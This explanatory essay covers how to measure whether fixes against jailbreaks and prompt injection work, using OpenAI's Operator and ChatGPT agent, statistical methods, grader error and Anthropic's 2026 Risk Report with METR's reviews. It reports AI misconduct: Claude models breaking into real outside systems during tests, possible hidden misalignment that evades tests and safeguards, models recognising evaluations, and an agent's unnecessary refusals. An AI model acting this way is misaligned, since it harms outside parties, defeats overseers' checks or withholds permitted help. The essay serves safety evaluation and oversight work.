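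OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attacks to find weaknesses in a web-browsing agent before criminals do. According to TechInformed, OpenAI trains updated models against the attacks it discovers and adjusts its other safeguards, but doesn't offer guarantees. A developer that works this way should keep at least one attacker, human or automated, out of training. Otherwise, a falling attack success rate might only mean that the model has learned to resist the one attacker it was trained against.

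### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI updated both of these products after red teaming, and its system cards show roughly how much an outsider can learn about the retests.

Operator, released in January 2025, was an agent that used a web browser on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a sensible order of work. Staff attacked a version with no mitigations, and OpenAI added a first set of fixes. Outside testers then ran an adaptive test of those fixes, looking for ways around the safeguards, and OpenAI added more fixes in response. The card's red-teaming section doesn't mention another outside test of the later fixes, and it gives no success rates for any round.

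OpenAI measured prompt injection separately. *AI Agents Need Guardrails*, a blog post about the card, reports that Operator's susceptibility on a set of test scenarios fell from 62% without mitigations to 23% with them. The security company ControlPlane reports that a monitor built to detect these attacks improved from catching 79% of a set of 77 attacks (about 61) to 99% (76). If OpenAI used some of those attacks to improve the monitor, the 99% partly reflects attacks the monitor had already been adjusted to catch. Both results come from fixed sets, so neither shows how well the monitor would do against an attacker who knew about it.

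Four months later, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, and left the monitor unchanged. In an addendum about the move, OpenAI (2025) reports that it reran the same prompt-injection evaluation and found 20% susceptibility, down from 23%. This regression test suggests that the problem had not got worse.

The addendum's scores on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, also appear inconsistent with the original card. The addendum gives the old Operator 0.37 and the new one 0.97, but the original card gave Operator 0.66 and ordinary GPT-4o 0.37. The two documents label the measure differently, which may explain the discrepancy. Someone may also have copied the wrong column, in which case the improvement was about half as large as the addendum suggests. OpenAI could not run at least one newer test on the old Operator because its testing software had changed, which is another reason to keep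 earlier versions in working order.

#### Seven attacks, "all patched"

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browsing with other tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that AISI found seven universal attacks on the agent's biological safeguards "over four rounds of iteration and patching". OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give AISI the updated system for further testing.

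The card does not say what kind of retest confirmed the patches, and gives no success rate from before or after them. Because AISI kept attacking as OpenAI made changes, the later rounds were probably adaptive tests of the earlier patches. But readers don't know how many attacks AISI found in each round. If it found four, then two, then one, then none, the safeguards were becoming hard to beat, but not if it found one in the first round and two in each of the others. OpenAI could have published these counts, along with the hours AISI spent on each round, without helping attackers much.

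AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety work, makes the related criticism that because OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities red teams found, outsiders no longer know how hard it is to find one. I agree, and the problem goes beyond OpenAI. Every fix makes the previous red-team result out of date, including its reassuring parts.

Other testers submitted 16 sets of conversations that exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either patched these or decided, after a manual review, that the content was allowed. Both can be reasonable responses, but the card doesn't give the number in each group, so outside readers can't tell how many fixes needed a retest.

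OpenAI tested its monitor for biology conversations on difficult examples, including successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous ones. The set also included borderline cases, so readers can't tell from the 84% how many of the previously missed jailbreaks the new version would still miss.

After the launch, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to look for a single prompt that would get the released agent to answer ten dangerous questions. This was an adaptive test of the product people were using, which is the right kind to run after patching. Such tests are still needed. The security company Penligent reports that OpenAI mitigated the specific jailbreaks AISI found in GPT-5.6 before launch, but that AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

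### Side effects of a fix

The most common side effect is more false positives. OpenAI deliberately made the first Operator cautious, and it passed only 55% of a test for unnecessary refusals, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. On a separate test of agent tasks, unnecessary refusals fell from 30% to 13% with the o3 version, which also refused harmful tasks at least as often as before. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

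An average over all traffic can hide a fix's effect on particular users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for questions about chemistry than for ordinary traffic. The rise across all traffic was 0.38 points, but most people never ask Claude about chemistry, and the classifier might wrongly block a chemistry teacher every week. The invented company did well to test its filter on harmless questions about medicines instead of on a random sample of chats. Developers can also ask red teamers to report unnecessary refusals as they work; the testers of ChatGPT agent flagged 25.

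A classifier can stop more attacks by blocking more of everything, so it helps to hold the false-positive rate constant when comparing attack success rates. Before comparing their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted most of them to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public dataset.

Some fixes make a product less useful without causing any refusals. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with its memory switched off, so that hidden instructions couldn't steal data from it, and limited what the agent could download. A false-positive rate wouldn't measure the loss of those features. Shi and colleagues found that adding a warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt not to reveal private information cut the success rate of the strongest calendar attack from 94.6% to 6.2%. But some users want an agent to send their passport number to an airline, and the warning could interfere with that.

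Old failures can also return. ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions on webpages in 95% of tests based on red-team scenarios, up from 89% for the o3 version of Operator. But it resisted attempts to steal data already in the conversation 78% of the time, down from 80%, and attempts to steal data it would have had to fetch 67% of the time, down from 75%. The drop from 80% to 78% could easily be chance. The drop from 75% to 67% is more worrying, though OpenAI's table doesn't give the number of scenarios. These scores are for the model alone, without OpenAI's other protections.

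The simplest precaution is to rerun every attack that a fix has stopped on each new version. These regression tests should cover each layer separately as well as the finished product, since GPT-6.2 Astra's full safeguards hid the loss of the model's own refusals. When the invented company retrains its chatbot, it should repeat the original 200 attempts with the filter on and again with it off.

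## Calculating and presenting the change

Suppose the invented company replaces its filter with a better one that reads the whole conversation instead of each request separately. Without any filter, 60 of the 200 attacks succeeded (30%). With the new filter, 2 of the same 200 succeed (1%).

The absolute reduction is 30% − 1% = 29 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 29 ÷ 30, or about 97%. The company should publish the counts as well as the percentages. A cut from 0.3% to 0.01% is also a reduction of about 97%, but the failure was already rare before mitigation.

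### The margin of error

Two successes in 200 attempts don't establish that the true rate is exactly 1%. The usual textbook margin of error works badly for rates this low: it gives a range of −0.4% to 2.4%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For an observed rate p in n attempts, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.01 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. For the 30% result it runs from about 24% to 37%. The two ranges are far apart, so luck is a very unlikely explanation for the improvement.

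If no attack had succeeded after the fix, the company still couldn't say that the rate was zero. A quick rule puts the 95% upper bound at 3 ÷ n, which is 1.5% for 200 attempts. If the true rate were 1.5%, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. (The Wilson formula gives 1.9%, because it allows for error in both directions, so the company should name its method.)

These calculations treat the 200 attacks as independent draws from all the attacks that people might try. If the testers wrote 20 versions of each of ten tricks, they have closer to ten tests than 200, and the true uncertainty is much larger than calculated.

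### What happened to each attack

Since the company ran the same attacks twice, it can match each attack's two results.

| | Failed after the fix | Succeeded after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before the fix | 59 | 1 |
| Failed before the fix | 139 | 1 |

The filter stopped 59 attacks, but one still works, and one that failed before now works. The rates of 30% and 1% can't show this, because they would be the same if the filter had stopped 58 attacks and missed two old ones. The filter might have caused the new success, or the attack might always have worked occasionally and happened to fail the first time. The company can find out by running it 20 times on each version.

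Matching also helps to detect smaller improvements. Suppose a weaker fix had cut the successes from 60 to 50. If the company treated those counts as two separate samples, they would be compatible with no improvement. McNemar's test instead uses only the attacks whose results changed. If 12 attacks stopped working and 2 started, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. If 40 stopped and 30 started, it would do so about 28% of the time, and the company would have little evidence that the fix had helped.

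### Attackers who keep trying

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. Across the Wilson interval, that chance ranges from about 25% to 97%, so 200 tests provide fairly little information about the risk from an attacker who can try 100 times. A report can also present the improvement as the number of attempts an attacker needs for an even chance of success, which rose from 2 before the fix to 69 after it.

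The formula fails when attempts aren't independent. The 1% could mean that every attack works one time in a hundred, or that two attacks always work and 198 never do. In the first case, 100 tries with any one attack would succeed at least once 63% of the time. In the second, repeating a randomly chosen attack wouldn't help, but anyone who knew one of the two working attacks would succeed immediately. Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chances. On the other hand, a developer that suspends suspicious accounts may stop them before the hundredth attempt.

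Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for requests that differ in difficulty. They try each harmful request n times, estimate how the chances of success vary between requests, and predict the share that would succeed within a larger number of tries, N:

1 − (1 − share succeeding within n tries) × (n/N)^α

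The lower α is, the less likely further attempts are to succeed on the remaining requests. If half the requests succeeded within 100 tries and α were 0.4, the formula would predict about 80% within 1,000. If all requests were equally difficult, the figure would be 99.9%. In their experiments, 100 tries per request were enough to predict the result at 1,000 to within 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. A developer with enough time can instead run each attack 10 or 100 times and report the results directly.

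### The cost to other users

The company also asks the chatbot 400 harmless questions about medicines. Before the fix, the model's own refusals blocked 4 of them (1%, with an interval of 0.4% to 2.5%). With the filter, the system blocks 20 (5%, with an interval of 3.3% to 7.6%). The share of harmless questions blocked rises by 4 percentage points, a fivefold increase.

Harmless questions are usually far more common than attacks, so comparing the 29-point fall in successful attacks directly with the 4-point rise in blocked harmless questions would be misleading. If the chatbot received 10,000 harmless medical questions and 10 attacks a day, the filter would stop about 3 successful attacks and block 400 more harmless questions. That might be a good trade if the attacks sought information about poisons, but a terrible one if they only tried to make the chatbot swear.

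### When two rates are not comparable

A drop in the attack success rate is evidence that a fix worked only if nothing else changed between the two tests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They find that red-teaming studies often make invalid comparisons, similar to judging a drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with another drug's three-year rate.

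#### A different number of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a case in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response to each. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the scores couldn't show which method was better. The researchers also sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

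The same mistake could make a useless fix look excellent. If an attack works on 3% of tries both before and after the fix, but the company allows 20 tries before it and only one after, the attack's success rate will appear to fall from 46% to 3%.

Even when every attack gets the same number of tries, the choice of that number can affect the conclusion. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with equal limits on calls to the model. With 5 calls, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N, a simpler method, on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, 96% to 91.5%. A developer should therefore report results at several limits, such as 1, 10 and 100 tries.

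Rates can also differ because they count different things. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in one of the company's public red-teaming contests, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts broke a model, while 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) broke one at least once. Comparing the percentage of attempts that succeeded in one round with the percentage of participants who succeeded in another would be meaningless.

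#### A different grader

Automated graders usually decide which attacks succeeded, and their results can differ widely. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders with human labels on 596 responses. The error rates imply that people judged about 45% of the responses harmful. A classifier trained for the task would have labeled 53% harmful, and three small chat models prompted to act as graders would have labeled 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao didn't tune the prompts, so better wording might have helped the chat models. Even so, switching graders between rounds could make a large improvement appear or disappear.

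Keeping the same grader is not always enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula for the rate that a grader will report on average:

reported rate = (share of harmful answers it catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose the invented company's grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 30% of answers were harmful before mitigation, the grader would flag 30.5%, which is close enough. If 1% were harmful afterward, it would flag 5.9%, because nearly all the answers would be harmless and it would wrongly flag 5% of those. The measured rate would fall only about fivefold, although the true rate fell thirtyfold.

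Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. In this example, precision is 89% before the fix and 15% after it, so the company has to measure it separately in each round. When only a few answers are flagged, people can check all of them, along with a sample of the unflagged ones.

A fix can also change how often the grader is wrong. When Gao put a polite refusal in front of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged, the chat models acting as graders reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. If a developer trained its model to apologise and the model still gave the harmful answer, such a grader might wrongly count the fix as a success.

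Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten harmless answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found that Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack in one comparison but became the weakest once they corrected for false alarms. They also found that graders did little better than chance, but they tested the graders only on responses that another grader had already flagged, which are probably harder to judge than most.

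#### A different success rule

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, asked an automated grader for ten verdicts on each jailbreak instead of one, and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". This lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the grader's verdicts, so it came from the grader, not the model under attack. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used very few prompts, but a developer could clearly produce an apparent double-digit improvement by switching to the stricter rule after its fix.

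#### A different set of attacks

New attacks may be easier or harder than the old ones, even if the same team writes them. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026) gave an AI attacker 45 versions of its instructions and collected more than 20,000 usable results from five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The instructions came from only five templates, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Developers should keep the testers' instructions the same in both rounds and publish at least a description of them.

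Retesting only the attacks that worked is also misleading. Some of the invented company's 60 successes were probably lucky. If each of the 60 attacks worked half the time, about 30 would fail on a second try even without a fix. Repeating all 200 attacks reduces this problem, because some that failed by bad luck will succeed the second time.

The requests themselves have to be harmful too. In one published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions such as how to succeed on adult dating apps. A model that learned to refuse these would get a better safety score, even though the refusals would be false positives.

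### When a rate makes no sense

The effort a search took is more informative than a success rate when each attempt builds on the last, as in the invented company's adaptive retest.

Suppose five experts each spend up to 40 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in the invented chatbot. Before the fix, all five find one, after 2, 3, 5, 8 and 20 hours. After the fix, five equally skilled experts try. One succeeds after 30 hours and the other four run out of time.

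Averaging only the successful searches gives 7.6 hours before the fix and 30 after it, a fourfold increase. But this ignores the 160 hours that the other four experts spent without finding anything. *TRACE* (2026) uses a formula that includes failed searches:

cost per jailbreak = average cost of a search ÷ share of searches that succeed

The average effort per jailbreak is the total effort divided by the number of jailbreaks. It was 38 ÷ 5 = 7.6 hours before the fix and 190 ÷ 1 = 190 hours after it, 25 times as much. At $150 an hour, the cost per jailbreak rises from $1,140 to $28,500. The figure after the fix is very rough because it rests on only one success, and the true average could plausibly be as low as 34 hours or as high as several thousand.

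If nobody had succeeded in 200 hours, the company could give a lower bound on the hours per jailbreak, as Timm and colleagues do for models they fail to break. By the same rule of 3, the bound is 200 ÷ 3, or about 67 hours, provided that experts are equally likely to succeed in any hour.

The company can also show the share of searches that had succeeded by each point in the search. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) plots this share as a curve for attacks on AI agents and counts a search that ends without a jailbreak as lasting longer than its limit. In the invented example, the share that had succeeded by hour 8 was 80% before the fix and zero after it.

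For automated attacks, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead measures the computing power needed to reach a chosen success rate. He et al. object that outsiders can't measure this for closed models, and that computing power isn't interchangeable with access to the target. Calls to the model may be scarcer than computing power for an attacker whose account could be suspended.

### A model results table and summary

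The company could publish its results in this form.

| Measure | Before the filter | With the filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, one try each | 60 of 200 (30%; 95% interval 24% to 37%) | 2 of 200 (1%; 0.3% to 3.6%) | Down 29 points, or 97% |
| Results for each attack | 60 succeeded, 140 failed | 2 succeeded, 198 failed | 59 stopped, 1 still works, 1 newly works |
| Chance of a success in 100 independent tries | Over 99.9% | 63% (about a quarter to 97%) | Down about 37 points |
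| Harmless medical questions blocked | 4 of 400 (1%; 0.4% to 2.5%) | 20 of 400 (5%; 3.3% to 7.6%) | Up 4 points |
| Experts who found a universal jailbreak within 40 hours | 5 of 5, in 38 hours altogether | 1 of 5, in 190 hours altogether | Cost per jailbreak up about 25 times, very uncertain |
| Test conditions | Same attacks, questions, grader and success rule | Same | Only the filter changed |

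The summary in the system card could read:

"We ran the same 200 attacks once without the new filter and once with it. Successes fell from 60 (30%) to 2 (1%, 95% interval 0.3% to 3.6%), and one of those 2 attacks had failed without the filter. The filter also blocked 20 of 400 harmless medical questions, up from 4 without it. At a 1% success rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once."

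## Stating the risk that remains

The invented company's summary ends with a 63% chance that someone who makes 100 attempts will get a usable answer. To judge whether the company should have released the chatbot, readers would also need to know how many people are likely to try, what those people could do with an answer, and who decided that the risk was acceptable. NIST's framework and the EU Code both call for some account of the remaining risk, but developers have to decide for themselves how to word and quantify it.

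### What a usable statement contains

The company could publish this:

"A user can still get usable instructions for making a poison, and one such answer could lead to a death. At 10 attacks a day, we expect about 37 usable answers a year (plausibly 10 to 130), compared with about 1,100 without the filter. We guess that 1 in 1,000 recipients would act on the answer, but the true share could be ten times higher or lower. We designed the safeguards to stop people with ordinary accounts and a few hours to spare, not experts who spend a week on the problem. Our head of safety accepted this risk on April 2. She will review the decision if anyone publishes a working jailbreak, if attacks exceed 50 a day, or before we give the chatbot new tools."

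The 37 is 1% of 3,650 attacks a year, and its range comes from the 95% interval around the 1%. Multiplying by the guess about how many recipients would act gives roughly one attempted poisoning every 27 years. The pessimistic ends of both ranges give more than one a year, and the optimistic ends give one in 1,000 years. Most of that spread comes from the guess, which covers a hundredfold range, while the test results cover a thirteenfold one. Another 1,000 test attacks would therefore help much less than talking to people who investigate poisonings. Some recipients would also have found instructions elsewhere, so the chatbot's own contribution is smaller than these figures.

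How strong the safeguards have to be depends on which attackers they are meant to stop. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a concern about sophisticated actors who can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. With such attackers in mind, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which would have been a strange decision if it had been worried only about unskilled attackers.

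A statement of the remaining risk should also cover the help that the developer allows. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. Fable 5's classifiers should block automated exploit writing, but Anthropic is willing to let the model find software flaws that other widely available models can also find. Someone could misuse that help without a jailbreak, and attack success rates would not include that misuse.

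Naming who accepted the risk makes it harder for the decision to be made by default. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority, numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. In the invented company, the head of safety is a better choice to accept the risk than the manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

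### Why "no universal jailbreak was found" is not enough

A developer that writes "no universal jailbreak was found" is reporting a search result that could be the same for a harmless model and a very dangerous one. Even full details of the search would only help readers judge how hard such a jailbreak is to find, not how much harm it would do.

The search may also miss the failure that matters most. A poisoner needs only one answer, and the hypothetical filter might stop every universal jailbreak but still let through those 37 answers a year.

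The result is still good evidence about one part of the likelihood, especially when the attackers knew the safeguards well. The developer then has to combine it with an estimate of what a successful attacker could do, and explain why the resulting risk is acceptable.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) attempts an overall judgement of this kind. It assesses the risk that the company's models could contribute substantially to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions, and rates that risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

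Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to July 15. These include "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and is used only inside Anthropic. A system card for a released model would not normally cover such a model. Anthropic assesses misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and help with chemical and biological weapons. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low".

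#### The argument about misalignment

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic counts a model's processing as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so testers should find it, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

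Anthropic then divides the risk into three parts. For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Anthropic's claim about mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Catastrophic harm is somewhat likely to be mitigated |
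| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated |

Anthropic makes three more claims to support the table. It considers the models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act in secret. It also argues that it has considered enough ways a catastrophe could happen, and that the risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low.

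By this argument, the total risk would be very low. Anthropic rates it "low" rather than "very low" because it has become less certain. Because the company published both ratings, readers can see how much its doubts changed the result. But they can't tell from the word "low" alone whether it means one chance in 100 or one in 100,000.

Dividing the risk into parts makes it easier to see which claim a critic rejects. Mowshowitz accepts the division as a matter of accounting but doubts that anybody can measure the parts. He also rejects the claim that Anthropic would probably mitigate the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that such misalignment would already have escaped Anthropic's tests, so the company would have been badly wrong about its model.

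Suppose there is a 1% chance of hidden misalignment that would cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it. If safeguards stop 90% of catastrophes in general, the remaining risk would be 0.1%. But if a model that can fool the tests can usually fool the safeguards too, the safeguards might stop only 30% in this case, and the remaining risk would be 0.7%. The calculation has to use the safeguards' success rate against models that have passed the tests.

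#### The stated limitations

Anthropic lists four main ways it could be wrong. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow. They might recognise evaluations more often than it thinks. And some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The most serious possibility is that the models have covert capabilities, because Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail. The claims are therefore not separate layers of protection. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised a concern he shares, that a company that knows how it will test its models is likely to shape them to do well on those tests.

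The "low" rating also applies only to the harms within its scope, not to everything the models might do. The misalignment section covers deliberate harm by a model and excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objects that much of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was a side effect of models pursuing other goals. He also finds it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its core threat models, although he understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own.

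#### Chemical and biological misuse

In the report, Anthropic corrects its earlier judgement about misuse. Its blocking classifiers failed to cover contractors' exchanges with its models from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it published its February report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says that Anthropic has since revised its rating for help with weapons that already exist, though the new rating is no higher than "low".

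Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the gap may have added little risk. But a before-and-after test of the classifiers would not have revealed the gap, because they could have worked perfectly wherever they were running. A developer's statement should list where a safeguard operates, and someone should check that list against the actual systems.

#### Evidence that arrived after the cut-off

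On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which Anthropic found in August. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

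The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show that those safeguards failed. But they are relevant to how soon Anthropic would notice harmful behaviour, which is part of its argument that it would mitigate the harm. A statement of remaining risk should therefore list the kinds of discovery that would make the company reconsider its rating, and the date it stopped collecting evidence.

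### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of the safeguards or Anthropic's success in aligning the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

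The two organisations therefore gave the same rating for different reasons. A low rating based on good safeguards might still hold when a somewhat more capable model arrives, but one based on the models being unable to do enough damage becomes harder to justify with every increase in capability. On METR's reasoning, the decision should be reopened when a more capable model arrives, even if nothing has gone wrong.

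#### What the reviewers could see

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their text or stopped them from publishing it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its feedback. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would assume.

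Giving an assessor more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, METR saw extensive private data. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Such a table shows readers how much they are taking on trust, although it doesn't let them check the conclusion.

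#### Agreement on the rating, disagreement on the evidence

METR has several times accepted Anthropic's rating while criticising its reasons. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but considered several supporting claims weak. METR's confidence came partly from weeks of deployment without major incidents. Nobody yet knew about the January break-in by an early version of the same model. The break-in happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about deployment, but it went unnoticed for about seven months. That is a good reason to write "no known incidents" and to describe how hard anyone looked for them.

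In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July 15. That disagreement could matter more than the shared rating, because companies use thresholds to decide when to take further precautions.

Anthropic had also changed its definitions of the thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons since February. Mowshowitz considers the new research threshold harder to understand but fine. He expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold once a model that seems harmless has crossed it, but he would rather companies kept to their thresholds even when that seems pointless. Developers sometimes have good reasons to revise a threshold, but when they revise one, they should also publish the result under the old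 definition so that readers can tell whether the risk or the definition changed.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly to relying on outside reviewers. She argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's numbered claims are a step towards such structure because they gave Mowshowitz and METR something specific to dispute, but they can't provide the missing methods of measurement.

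### Rating a single jailbreak

An overall judgement like Anthropic's is too broad to help staff decide how to respond to a new jailbreak. The common severity scale that Anthropic proposed after the Fable 5 bypass would help them do that. Anthropic published an early draft of the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July 2026.

The scale has four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools and information that are already available.
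- **Breadth** is how many different targets or offensive tasks the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

An assessor adds the axis scores to get a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it, for example if a jailbreak has no near-term fix or becomes much more dangerous when combined with another. This rule prevents a developer under pressure to keep a product on sale from lowering a high level afterwards, although the developer could still choose low scores on the axes.

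Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak gets a model to find this flaw today, the attacker gains nothing, because every security scanner already detects it. The capability-gain score is therefore 0, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how easy it was to discover or use. The same jailbreak, producing the same model behaviour, would have received a higher level in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw.

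#### Measuring against other available tools

For a decision about one jailbreak in one product, the most important factor is usually how much it helps someone beyond what they can already find elsewhere. A company that treated every forbidden answer as an emergency would spend its time on answers that anyone could get from a search engine, and would probably block a lot of legitimate security work.

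The drawback appears when many developers use the same reasoning. If ten companies sell models that can be tricked into giving equally dangerous help, each can point to the other nine and score its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers have much more help than they would if all ten models were secure. The least careful developer would in effect set the standard for the rest. Anthropic's draft mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources" as possible baselines. It would help to specify whether the baseline includes what a competitor's model does when jailbroken, or only what its developer intended it to do.

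A score can also fall without any fix if a competitor releases a more capable model, or rise if a competitor repairs a weak one. Each score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools compared. Discoverability scores also need a date. Discoverability is zero if the technique took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret, but that score becomes wrong if the secret leaks.

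Assessors also have to judge a technique separately from its demonstration, as with the Fable 5 bypass. A zero on capability gain ends the scoring before anyone considers breadth, so they should try the technique on harder tasks before entering that zero.

One remedy would be to publish two scores for capability gain on the severity scale, one measured against all available tools and the other against tools that don't use AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Risk Report already covers both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add given that other companies' models exist.

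### Outside tests of released models

Outsiders can test some of a developer's claims by attacking the product it sells. They can also run the same attacks on several companies' models, which a developer is unlikely to do fairly in its own report.

#### FAR.AI's leaderboard

For FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard, Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities. Attackers can combine these in more than 100 million ways. The researchers picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team screened each combination on a few harmful requests, then tried the promising ones on 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks.

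| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

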